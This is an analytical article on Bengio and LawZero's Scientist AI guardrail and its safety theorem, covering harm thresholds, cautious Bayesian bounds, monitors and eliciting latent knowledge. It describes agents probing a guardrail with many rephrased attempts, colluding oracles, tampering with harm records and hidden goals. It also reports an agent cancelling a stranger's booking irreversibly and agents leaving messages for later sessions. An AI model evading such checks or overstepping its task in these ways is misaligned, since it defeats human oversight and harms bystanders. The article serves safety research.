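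Because the log-odds of zero are infinite, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a chosen floor with the floor itself. If the floor were 0.01%, an action that raised the risk of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a million would appear not to increase it. A guardrail against catastrophes would need a much lower floor and a Predictor that could distinguish such small risks.

Bengio says the threshold for blocking an action should depend on the kind of harm. A hospital might allow an action that doubles the risk of a slow website but block one that raises the odds of a data leak by more than 5%.

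### A hundred small risks

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a day, and a threshold for each action doesn't limit their combined risk. The increase in the third row of the table is only 0.095 on the log-odds scale. If a hundred such increases simply added up, the total would be about 9.5, which would raise the risk from 0.1% to about 93%.

That is a pessimistic way to combine them, suited to actions that build on one another, such as the steps of a single break-in. If each action instead added a separate 0.01 percentage points, the total risk would be only about 1.1%. That would still be an increase of 2.4 in log-odds, more than three times the threshold that each action stayed below.

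The July paper therefore sets a second limit, for the whole deployment, on how much higher the odds of harm can be when the guardrail makes all the decisions than when the system always withholds. Bengio and colleagues say the single-action rule does not guarantee that this limit is met, even with perfect probabilities. A guarantee also requires showing, or assuming, how the small increases in the odds of harm from individual actions combine in a particular deployment.

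The scaffold could enforce the second limit with a running budget. If the total were 0.69, the hospital's agent could take seven actions that each added 0.095, and the scaffold would block the eighth. Sharing the budget equally among a hundred actions would allow each one only 0.0069, a rise from 0.1% to about 0.1007%. Such a small difference is far harder to detect than a doubling.

Bengio and colleagues also mention resetting the budget after each episode, and leave the choice between these schemes to future work. Resets would suit an agent whose tasks are unrelated, but would be risky for one that can leave files or messages for its next session, as the ExploitGym agents did for one another.

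### How pessimistic should the estimate be?

The July design uses the posterior, which averages over possible explanations. Bengio's team had earlier studied a more cautious approach. In February 2024, Bengio wrote in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that people cannot risk a superintelligent system being confidently wrong about harm. An average can be wrong in this way if the correct theory has little weight.

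*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how a system could calculate an upper limit on the true risk without knowing which theory is correct. Suppose several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is correct. Following the majority goes wrong if the correct theory is in the minority. Using the highest risk estimate from any theory is safe, because the true risk cannot be higher, but a single overly pessimistic theory could then block every action. The 2024 method uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

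The simpler version assumes the observations are independent and come from a process that never changes. For each theory, the system multiplies the theory's posterior probability by the harm it predicts, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product. The paper proves that after enough observations this estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The proof doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and observations aren't independent when an agent keeps changing its surroundings.

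The second version drops that assumption. The system ranks the theories from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities as it goes down the list. It keeps a theory if that theory supplies at least a fraction α of the running total, including itself. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it has kept. Suppose three theories about a proposed action look like this:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Share of running total |
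|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 100% |
| B | 25% | 4% | 26% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 5% |

The ordinary average is 3.7%. If α is 30%, the system keeps only theory A and estimates a 1% chance of harm, which is less cautious than the average. If α is 10%, it also keeps theory B and the estimate is 4%. If α is 4%, it keeps all three theories and the estimate rises to 40%.

The proof says how small α must be. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system keeps the true theory at every step, and so:

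true risk ≤ highest risk predicted by any theory the system keeps

If δ is 5% and the true theory had a prior of one in a thousand, α must be below one in 20,000. Realistically, the prior would be much lower. If the prior halves with each extra bit of length, a true theory 100 bits long starts with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The system would then have to keep many far-fetched theories, and it would block any action that even one of them predicted would be disastrous.

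The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among those the system considers and the posterior probabilities to be exact. The paper leaves open how to obtain data about harm.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas in 2024 on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever had a visible pattern of ten features, each present or absent. A lever's average payout was the number of its present features that also appeared on a hidden list, and every pull added some random noise. The agent started by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learned from its payouts. A game lasted up to 25 pulls, but the machine exploded and ended the game if a payout went above a set level, so the most rewarding levers were also the most dangerous.

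The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail at several risk thresholds. They tested the two cautious methods, the ordinary average, and a "cheating" guardrail that had access to the hidden list.

At low thresholds, the cheating guardrail almost never let the machine explode. At a threshold of 10% per pull, explosions were common even though its probabilities were exactly right, because it limited the risk of each pull but not the total risk over the game. If every pull carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

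With a very small α, the second cautious method rejected almost everything, so the agent survived but earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it performed much like the ordinary average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The simpler method was about as restrictive as the second one with a small α, though the game violated the simpler method's assumptions.

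This gives little reason to prefer the cautious methods to the average that the July design uses. The game is also an easy case, because a computer can calculate the probabilities of 1,024 theories exactly. But it does show that α has a large effect, and nobody can use the proof to set α without knowing the prior probability of the true theory.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

Under the July design, people describe the harmful event in ordinary language. Other researchers working on AI with safety guarantees want a formula that gives 1 if harm has occurred and 0 if it hasn't. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such a formula is essentially impossible for matters involving people and society.

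Bengio and colleagues give examples of harmful events. One is a meaningful loss of people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system, for instance because it has copied itself to an outside server or persuaded its operators to disable monitoring. Another is a concentration of money, computing power or political influence in one actor's hands beyond a set level. Somebody would still have to choose that level and define "meaningful".

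Definitions like these would miss smaller wrongs. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian user who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. The user immediately asked it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't. A guardrail against loss of human control would have allowed this. A guardrail that covered every unfair act towards a stranger would need a very long list of harms, or a phrase so broad that people would disagree about its meaning.

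Bengio's answer to vague wording is a posterior that covers several readings at once. When a description of harm is ambiguous, he says, the probabilities move away from 0 and 1 and the guardrail will probably reject the request. Whether it does depends on how likely the dangerous reading is. Suppose the rule is "do not disrupt patient care", which could cover any outage (the broad reading) or only a missed treatment (the narrow one). If the scaffold withholds the patch, the risk is 0.1% under either reading. If it installs the patch, the risk is 3% under the broad reading and 0.1% under the narrow one. When the two readings are equally likely, the average risk of installing the patch is about 1.6%, and the guardrail blocks it. When the broad reading has a probability of only 2%, the average is about 0.16%, and the guardrail allows the patch. The 2024 method would block it in both cases, provided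 α was small enough to keep the broad reading.

A deeper objection is that a capable system will find gaps in any description of harm. Bengio and colleagues largely accept this. They write that a description with no such gaps would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that theirs does not have to be perfect because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. This is a good answer for the Predictor, since its training never rewards it for avoiding the harmful event. It is a weaker answer for the agent the guardrail checks, because that agent does pursue goals and the guardrail won't block anything the description leaves out.

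### When doing nothing is dangerous

The rule treats withholding an action as the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action.

The hospital has this problem, because the unpatched flaw lets outsiders crash the appointment system. Suppose the chance of a crash this month is 5% without the patch and 1% with it. A guardrail that checks only for leaked records blocks the patch and leaves the hospital exposed to crashes. If harm is defined as "a leak or a crash", its chance is about 3% with the patch and 5% without it, so the guardrail releases the patch, including the login account. That may also be the wrong decision, because a leak of every patient's records is much worse than a morning without appointments. The rule can't account for that difference because it uses only the chance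 that a harmful event happens, not how bad the event would be.

Setting a different threshold for each harm would help account for severity, but two thresholds can conflict if one rules out installing the patch and the other rules out delaying it. A good fallback often avoids the conflict. The hospital could install the patch without the account, or ask an engineer to install it within the hour. An agent controlling a vehicle or a power grid may not have time to ask anyone, so its designers would have to work out the safe default in advance.

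Agents can also cause harm by stopping too early. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined coding tasks in which the agent's software worked as requested. With the model GLM-5.3, 57% of runs omitted a required safety step and 30% included a forbidden action, with some runs doing both. Another AI model labelled the runs. In a separate example, an agent added a "remember me" option to a backup program's login page but didn't add a check to reject expired sessions. Every action it took was acceptable, but an old login would keep working for longer than it should.

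A guardrail that only assessed proposed actions would have had nothing to block. The same rule could cover such cases if the scaffold treated "declare the task finished" as an action. The Predictor would then compare the harm if the agent stopped now with the harm if it had to continue. It would also have to notice missing steps, which current models do poorly. The best of the 14 models that Feng and colleagues tested found 49% of them.

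### False alarms, delay and cost

Most alarms will be false if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents at a large company propose 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A guardrail that blocks 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the rest will stop about ten harmful actions and 100 harmless ones. Because about ten out of eleven alarms are mistakes, the staff who review them may start approving the blocked actions without looking.

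No guard can enforce every policy perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For many policies, no such algorithm exists. For example, no program can determine for every piece of code whether it will ever delete a certain file. Under such a policy, a guard that never misses a forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't show how often such mistakes would happen in practice, and it doesn't contradict LawZero, which promises only probabilities.

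False alarms do less harm when the agent can revise a blocked action. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, returns a short explanation when it blocks an action, and the agent proposes another. In the hospital, a message about the login account could be enough to get an acceptable patch a few seconds later. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent, which might also limit how much an overcautious guardrail hinders it.

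Speed is harder to judge without a working system. Each check needs two estimates per named harm, so five harms require ten estimates, and the slow route through the Explainer multiplies the work. If an agent takes 500 actions in an hour and each check takes two seconds, the checks add about 17 minutes. Lu and Bengio would check only "consequential" actions, which would save most of that time. But something has to decide which actions are consequential, and the running budget doesn't work if the scaffold skips the small ones.

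Wiblin suggested that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost, because it would require training two models. Bengio said this was roughly right, and pointed out that using a second full-size language model as a monitor costs just as much. For companies that already do that, switching could add little cost.

### Agents that search for a way past

An agent might also present its actions in ways that make the guardrail underestimate their harm. It could do this without planning to deceive, because only the versions that pass the guardrail get the task done.

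Repeated attempts make it much more likely that a harmful action gets through. If the guardrail wrongly passed 1% of harmful proposals and its errors were independent, an agent that submitted 100 versions of the same harmful action would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The feedback that makes false alarms less disruptive would also help such an agent. The scaffold could limit the number of attempts and keep rejected proposals in the context, where many near-identical ones would be evidence about the agent's aims.

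Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the completely adversarial case is "hopeless", because some way around an imperfect guardrail will always exist. His partial remedy is for the system to estimate how far it can trust each answer. If the Predictor puts the harm at 0.15% with the patch and 0.1% without it, the rule allows the patch. If the first figure could plausibly be as high as 0.4%, the scaffold can use that instead, which gives an added risk of 1.4, enough to block the patch. This protects against inputs that the system recognises as unfamiliar, but not against those that lead it to a wrong answer with high confidence. Bengio's longer-term answer is to train the agent and the guardrail together, which doesn't help with agents that other companies have built.

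Lu and Bengio propose adding a silent monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports to people by a separate route. The agent gets no response from the monitor, so it has nothing to learn from. A guardrail cannot be silent in this way, because every refusal gives the agent information.

Tampering with the record of harm would be even more serious, because the guardrail's data come from that record. The 2024 paper compares two theories, one about whether harm has occurred and one about whether anyone has recorded it. They make identical predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. Averaging their predictions would dilute the first theory's estimate of the risk from tampering. With a small enough α, the cautious method very probably keeps both theories, so the guardrail can block the first attempt if the first theory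 counts tampering as harmful.

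## Does the mathematical argument show that a dangerous predictor is unlikely?

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm, so a Predictor that kept underestimating harm could let almost anything through. The main theorem of the July 2026 safety paper puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces such a Predictor. The proof is short and valid. But the limit is the product of two numbers that nobody can currently measure, and Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove that this product is tiny.

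*A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025) sketched an earlier, simpler argument. A non-agentic Predictor should achieve the lowest possible training error, which puts agentic ones at a disadvantage. Training would also not depend on how the Predictor's answers affect the outside world, so influencing the world would bring no advantage in training. This argument is incomplete because real training stops before the error reaches its minimum. Bengio's post on guardrails had already listed the potentially dangerous errors of an imperfect Predictor as an open problem, and the theorem is an attempt to address them.

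### What makes a Predictor dangerous

People first choose a harmful event H. The definition then uses the added risk over a whole deployment, which the paper calls the residual risk of a Predictor Q:

a(Q) = log-odds(H if guarded Q runs) − log-odds(H if the system always withholds)

A negative result counts as zero. Q is dangerous if a(Q) is above a limit people set. With a limit of 0.69, for example, a Predictor that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% would add 2.3 and be dangerous.

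The probabilities in this definition come from the posterior, so a Predictor can't pass as safe by underestimating its own danger. But the definition excludes harms the posterior misses, such as poisoning by a new compound whose toxicity nothing in the data suggests.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares Predictors within a loss band, a group with nearly the same training error. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones in general would mostly show that training reduces error. For a trained Predictor, the comparison group is all the possible starting networks that would have nearly the same error by chance, before any training. Very few random networks would, but the group is still mathematically well defined.

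The theorem uses two numbers:

- R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band at the start of training.
- C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction, in any band and at any step.

At every training step, the theorem states:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

An example with invented numbers contains the whole proof.

| Loss band | Share of training runs now in the band | Dangerous at the start | Factor | Dangerous now |
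|---|---|---|---|---|
| High error | 10% | 0.2 in a billion | 1 | 0.2 in a billion |
| Medium error | 30% | 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1,000 in a billion |
| Low error | 60% | 0.5 in a billion | 200 | 100 in a billion |

The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is the average of the last column, weighted by the share of runs in each band:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 100 ≈ 360 in a billion

Each entry in the last column is at most C × R, because it is a starting fraction of at most R multiplied by a factor of at most C. The overall chance is an average of these entries, so it is also at most C × R. Here R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, so the limit is one in a million.

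If R were 1% and C were still 1,000, the limit would be 10, which rules nothing out because no probability can be above 1. The theorem is useful only when C is smaller than 1/R.

Formally, the paper requires only that C be finite. This is a weak condition because the paper also assumes that training can reach only Predictors that had some chance of occurring at the start. With a limited number of bands, a finite C then always exists, because no fraction can rise above 100%. So the safety case depends on the size of the two numbers, neither of which the theorem supplies.

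The limit also applies to each step separately. If engineers saved 50 versions from a run and chose one after testing them all, the limit would rise from one in a million to 50 in a million, since any of the 50 might be dangerous.

### Ten thousand coordinated errors

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. They compare such a harm to a needle in a haystack, which nobody finds reliably without some signal that they are getting closer. In his talk on agency and predictive power, Bengio similarly said that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

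Their main example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe psychological harm to a number of users who were healthy at first. To cause it, the chatbot would have to make each user more vulnerable over a long series of conversations, and the guardrail would have to judge each step safe. Suppose there are 100 users and 100 critical replies to each, and 1% of the Predictors in a band misjudge any particular reply. If the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors that misjudged all 10,000 replies would be:

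0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10 to the power −20,000

Requiring every reply to slip through probably overstates how hard the harm is to cause. Even if only half of them had to, the fraction would still be below about 10 to the power −7,000. The result is so small because the calculation treats each error as an independent chance event.

### One false belief can cause them all

Errors in a neural network often share a cause. For example, a Predictor might have wrongly learned that it is harmless for a chatbot to encourage users to rely on it more than on their friends. It would then misjudge thousands of replies for the same reason.

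Suppose one Predictor in a million in some band has this belief, and the belief makes it misjudge each critical reply 99.9% of the time. Its chance of misjudging all 10,000 replies is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The dangerous fraction is therefore at least one in 22 billion, far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. If the belief made every error certain, the fraction would be at least one in a million, and with a C of 1,000 the theorem would allow a 0.1% chance of a dangerous Predictor. More users or longer conversations would not reduce that 0.1%.

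Claude Mythos 5 took a long series of harmful actions because it mistook the internet for a simulation. This shows how much damage one such error can do, but not how common these errors would be in a Predictor, which isn't trained as an agent.

Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R is the actual fraction of dangerous Predictors, whatever causes their errors. This defence of the theorem is correct, but it doesn't provide an estimate of R.

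The paper also gives a reason to expect correlated errors to be rare. A false belief that affects many answers should raise the training error and put the Predictor in a different band. The paper requires training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, so that errors about harm affect the training error.

Moving to another band doesn't solve the problem by itself, because R is the largest fraction in any band. Harmless Predictors would have to outnumber the dangerous ones wherever the dangerous ones ended up. The increase in error may also be too small to notice. Suppose questions about harm make up 1% of the training weight, and the false belief affects one in a thousand of them. Even if each wrong answer received a penalty of 4.6, which is the penalty for giving a 1% chance to something true, the total error would rise by only about 0.00005.

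Ambiguous evidence should reduce the danger somewhat. If the data left it unclear whether encouraging dependence was harmful, the posterior would assign some probability to harm, so a Predictor would have to be overconfident as well as mistaken to be dangerous.

The needle-in-a-haystack comparison also assumes that the coordination has to come from the Predictor. When the Predictor guards an agent, the agent can supply the coordination by repeatedly trying to get past it, so the Predictor needs only a blind spot to be dangerous. The paper's analysis excludes deliberately hostile queries.

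### A Predictor that answers 50% to everything

Some dangerous Predictors are also very simple, such as one that gives every statement a probability of 50%. When the guardrail compares the probability of harm from releasing a reply with the probability of harm from withholding it, both are 50%, so the added risk is zero. The guardrail therefore releases every reply, which is dangerous if the chatbot is manipulative.

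Many untrained networks could behave like this. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting from networks whose answers are close to 50%, because dangerously low estimates of harm would then be rare. That reasoning works for a guardrail that blocks anything above a fixed level of risk, but not for the paper's rule, which depends on the difference between two estimates. Under that rule, most Predictors in the bands at the start of training might be dangerous. R would then be close to 1, and the theorem would give no protection in any band.

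This problem looks fixable. Nobody would release an untrained Predictor, so the analysis could cover only runs that had moved past the highest-error bands. A cap on total predicted harm would also help, because the guardrail would then block everything if its Predictor always answered 50%.

### The argument from high dimensions

An appendix to the paper gives a geometric reason for R to be small. A Predictor's errors form an arrow that starts at the posterior and has one coordinate for each question the Predictor can answer. In the simplest case, all the arrows in a loss band have the same length and are equally likely to point in any direction, so the band is the surface of a sphere.

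Let d be the number of dimensions and m the number that matter for the harmful event. On average, the harm-related dimensions account for a share m/d of an arrow's squared length. A Predictor is dangerous only if its share is well above average, at some level v. The appendix proves:

fraction with a share of at least v ≤ exp[−(d/2) × D]

D = v ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d))

D measures how far v is from the average share. In the table, the average share is always 1%.

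| Dimensions (d) | Harm-related dimensions (m) | Share needed for danger (v) | Upper limit on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2% | 10 to the power −850 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 10 to the power −350,000 |

A random arrow can easily have twice the average share in a thousand dimensions, but it almost never does in a million, for the same reason that a million coin tosses almost never give as many as 51% heads.

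A trained network is not a random arrow, so the full version of the limit includes three corrections:

dangerous fraction ≤ exp[T + S + ln N − G]

G is the geometric term, equal to (d/2) × D in the simple case. N is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm. S allows for starting networks that are more prone to dangerous errors than random arrows. T allows for the effect of training. It is large if something the training program can detect, such as how steeply the error changes, helps to identify the dangerous Predictors.

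Bengio and colleagues expect T and ln N to grow roughly in line with m, which they take to be far smaller than d. These corrections may still be too large. In the second row of the table, G is about 1,960. Corrections of just 1 for each of the 10,000 harm-related dimensions would add 10,000 and make the limit useless. In the third row, G is about 807,000, so the same corrections would hardly matter. The argument therefore depends heavily on how unusual a Predictor's errors must be before it becomes dangerous, which the paper doesn't estimate for any real harm.

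d is also probably far smaller than the number of possible questions. A network computes all its answers from the same adjustable numbers, so changing one number alters many answers. This sharing lets the network use what it learns from one question to answer others, an ability Scientist AI needs more than most systems because it will rarely have access to the truth about people's intentions. But it also lets one false belief spread to thousands of answers.

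Bengio and colleagues allow for this in the appendix, where they write that G can collapse if harm-related errors align with changes to the network that barely affect its training error. Giving the network the false belief about the chatbot would be such a change.

### Could training make danger more common?

The argument that C is small depends on consequence invariance, the rule that training never favours a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Because this means training doesn't reward causing harm, it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if they happened to share some feature that training favours for other reasons.

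Such an accident could happen if training favours simple rules. The rule "gradual changes in a conversation are harmless" is simple and usually true, so a Predictor that learned it would answer most questions well but miss slow manipulation. C could then be large even though nothing had rewarded the Predictor for the harm. Consequence invariance therefore removes one important cause of a large C, but not the others.

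The theorem also treats training as an abstract process that moves Predictors around. *Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics* (Oberman, 2026) replaces that process with an explicit model of training. Adam Oberman is a mathematician at McGill University who also works at LawZero, so the paper is not an independent check. He submitted it on 10 July, about a week after LawZero announced the theorem, and it appears to be the only published follow-up so far.

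In his model, a network's adjustable numbers move downhill on the error surface while random noise pushes them around. He mostly assumes the surface is bowl-shaped. If unsafe networks have clearly higher error than the best one and the noise is strong enough, the chance of ending in the unsafe region shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This holds for regions whose shape doesn't become more complicated as dimensions are added.

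The path to the bottom of the bowl is a harder problem. Oberman gives an example on a number line where training starts at 10 and drifts toward 0, and the unsafe region runs from 4 to 6. The chance of being in that region is zero at the start, rises to 75% halfway there because the region lies on the route, and falls to about 3 in 100,000 once training has settled. In high dimensions, the temporary increase can be exponentially large.

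The July theorem's assumptions exclude this example, because in it training reaches a region that had no chance of occurring at the start. The example still shows that an unsafe region can be rare at the start and end of training but common in between. To rule this out in his own model, Oberman has to add a condition on the unsafe region's shape and its isolation from the rest of the space.

He acknowledges that the bowl shape fits fine-tuning or the last phase of training better than a full run from a random start. He also acknowledges that his results require unsafe networks to have noticeably higher error, so they can't cover a deceptive network with low error. He leaves that case to the guardrail, but the guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the same Predictor, so this is not very reassuring. The July theorem doesn't require dangerous Predictors to have higher error, but it does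 require them to be rare even among the most accurate ones, where rarity is hardest to check.

### What the theorem leaves out

Some harms take only one mistake. If a single wrong answer could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous organism, and 1% of the Predictors in a band would give that answer, R would be at least 1%. The theorem would still hold, but its limit would be useful only if C were well below 100. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument for a small R to harms that need many errors or very large ones.

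The guardrail also has to keep the risk of the whole deployment within the limit when the probabilities are perfect. As the example of a hundred small risks showed, the risks of actions that each pass the guardrail can add up to more than that limit. If this happened with the posterior itself, nearly every Predictor close to it would be dangerous too, and R would be close to 1. The paper assumes that the posterior stays within the limit and says that developers must check this for each deployment.

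A stricter limit leaves less risk from Predictors that count as safe, but it also makes more Predictors count as dangerous, which usually raises R. People have to choose the limit without being able to calculate how it affects that remaining risk or R.

The theorem covers a single Predictor that might become dangerous through its own errors. It doesn't cover cases where someone selects the training data or the prior to steer the posterior, or where several Predictors influence one another.

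The theorem supports only the claim that a dangerous result is unlikely if dangerous Predictors are rare enough at the start and training doesn't favour them too much. LawZero announced that, under stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small", and that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. In its plain-language explanation, LawZero goes further and states that "SAI training does not produce a schemer", although it adds that the assumptions would benefit from testing.

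### A weaker result for sceptics

For readers who doubt that C is small, the paper offers a simpler result that doesn't use it. Suppose that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior as training continues, and that the guardrail keeps the risk within the limit when it uses the posterior. The risk from the trained Predictor then approaches an acceptable level:

a(Qₜ) → a(posterior) ≤ limit, as training time t increases

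This replaces the argument about rare Predictors with the assumption that training succeeds, and it sets no limit on how long that takes. A company that stopped training after three months could not use the result to tell whether its Predictor was safe.

The Predictor would also have to be extremely accurate about small risks. If the posterior probability of harm is 1% and the Predictor estimates 0.01%, the error is less than one percentage point, but the Predictor has understated the odds about a hundredfold.

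The weaker result is still useful because it directs attention to the accuracy of a Predictor's estimates of harm, which researchers can partly measure. They can check whether the estimates improve with training and how large the remaining errors are, at least on problems where they know the right answer.

### A test that could refute the claim

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could disprove their claim that R is small. Researchers would train many networks separately from different random starting settings and record their errors. They would then search for dangerous Predictors in narrow loss bands, especially those where trained networks cluster. If dangerous Predictors were common in such a band, the claim would be false.

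The researchers would need to know how common dangerous Predictors are. Finding one through a determined search would not be enough, since nobody doubts that they exist. The paper suggests borrowing methods from physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level, with training error in place of energy. It also suggests adding noise during training to explore more of the Predictors in each band of training error.

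A failed search would prove much less. If researchers trained 3,000 networks and found no dangerous ones, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such networks were dangerous. To show in the same way that fewer than one in a billion were dangerous, they would have to train about three billion.

To test T, the correction for training, researchers could also take Predictors with similar errors, label some as dangerous by a rough measure, and check whether the information available to the training program predicts the labels. If it does, training could favour dangerous Predictors by accident. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that C is small, though only for the danger the measure captures.

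All these tests have the problem that the definition of danger uses the posterior, which nobody can calculate for a full-scale system. A sensible start would be a small problem where the posterior can be calculated exactly, such as the simulated slot machine with its 1,024 possible lists. Researchers could train thousands of small networks to estimate the risk of an explosion and count how many underestimate it on many levers. The count would not give a value of R for a large Predictor, but it would show whether the errors tend to be independent, as in the chatbot calculation, or to occur together.

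## Could the predictor hide knowledge or develop goals of its own?

LawZero concedes that the Predictor could contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. It considers hidden goals very unlikely because training never rewards them, but has not proved that they can't form. Even a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly might give manipulated answers if the prior favoured the wrong theories.

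### The long argument over oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how people might control a superintelligent oracle by keeping it "in a box", cut off from the outside world. But somebody has to read the answers, and a system with goals could choose answers that lead the reader to advance those goals.

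Bengio and colleagues describe this earlier work as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. They plan instead to train the system inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences. If that fails, LawZero will face the same containment problem as in 2012, with a guardrail that depends on the boxed system's own answers.

One idea from the oracle literature is to ask about a world that the oracle can't influence. For example, software could occasionally erase an answer before anyone reads it and score the oracle only on the erased answers. An oracle forecasting an election would then gain nothing by swaying voters, because no voter would see the scored forecasts. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested a similar approach in response to doubts about "a hidden agent under the hood". The system would make predictions for an imagined world in which it didn't exist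 or had no effect.

Raymond D, commenting on the 2025 paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that this protection fails if systems collude. Suppose two copies of an oracle make forecasts, and software erases the first copy's forecast but publishes the second's. The second copy could use its forecast to make events easier for the first to predict, and the first could do the same for the second another time. The July 2026 design removes the reward for this because it never scores a forecast on what happens after release.

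A guardrail also can't rely on predictions about an imagined world without the system, because its decisions are supposed to change what happens. The July design therefore treats each released answer as an intervention. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), the difference between an intervention and ordinary evidence matters only when a predictor models the process that produces its own reports. A capable Predictor would probably model that process, since its training data could include LawZero's papers. The 2025 paper claims that Scientist AI would have "no situational awareness", meaning no knowledge of what it is or of its circumstances. Raymond D similarly objects that a powerful system that generates hypotheses about the world is likely to generate some about itself.

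### The vault and the camera

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, meaning information a model has learned but doesn't report. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. Its developers have trained it to predict what the camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system may have inferred that the diamond is gone, but it still predicts the same picture. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that such a system only predicts what people's cameras will show.

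Training the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" may not teach it to report what it has inferred, because people can supply the right answer only in cases they understand. In all those cases, a system that reports what it has inferred gives the same answers as one that reports what a person at the screen would believe. When people make mistakes, training even favours the second system. If they label 10,000 examples and miss 20 thefts, the first system will disagree with 20 labels and the second will match them all.

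LawZero's method doesn't require anyone to label whether the diamond is there. The dataset would record the camera's output as a measurement and the guard's "all fine" as a communication act. "The diamond is in the vault" would be a latent statement, whose probability depends on how well it helps explain the records. In his summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin contrasts this with today's language models, which may represent the truth internally but answer as some persona would.

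Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves use this trick on one night in 1,000. Tonight's recording has a brief gap, which happens on 50% of the nights with a theft and 0.1% of the others. The posterior probability of a theft is:

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 33%

A guard who missed the gap would be sure the diamond was there, but a perfect Predictor would give a one-in-three chance that it was gone. The Predictor could separately predict that the guard would say the diamond was there.

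An imperfect Predictor might still answer 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues argue that such an error is hard to sustain on the slow route, where the answer has to follow from probabilities that training also checks. Here, those are how common thefts are and how often gaps occur with and without one. The Predictor could reach 0.1% by treating gaps as equally common on all nights. If it did so by predicting gaps on half of ordinary nights, thousands of recordings would contradict it, and training would penalise the error. But if it predicted gaps on only 0.1% of theft nights, training would penalise it very little, because there are only a handful of recorded thefts to learn from. This protection is therefore weakest for rare events with few records, which include most catastrophes.

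Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have only partly solved the problem. The Explainer can propose only what language can express, and a network may hold information in other forms, much as an experienced nurse can notice that a patient is getting worse before they can say why. A perfect Predictor would still use that information when assigning probabilities, but a real one might not.

In his talk on agency and prediction, Bengio argued that a partial solution is enough for safety. He treats the Predictor as labeling a statement true if its probability is close to 1, false if it is close to 0, and unknown if it is in between. At worst, he said, the system will answer "unknown" about something it could have deduced. If the system has enough data and computing power, people can trust its confident answers, and they should refuse any action when they don't know whether it is harmful.

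This works well for a mathematical conjecture, where a system that fails to use its knowledge might answer 50%, but less well for rare harms. A Predictor that didn't take into account the gap in the recording would give the usual rate of thefts, 0.1%, and Bengio's scheme would count that answer as a confident "false". His guarantee excludes such errors only once training has brought the answers close to the posterior, and people can't tell from the answer whether that has happened.

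An audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, and he said the meanings of latent statements could drift. He suggested checking them against a normal language model's output. That would catch a Predictor that had come to use "diamond" in a private sense. But it would be a poor test for the failure in the thought experiment, because a normal language model has learned to produce what people would say, and a Predictor that had learned to do the same would pass.

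### Goals that nobody trained for

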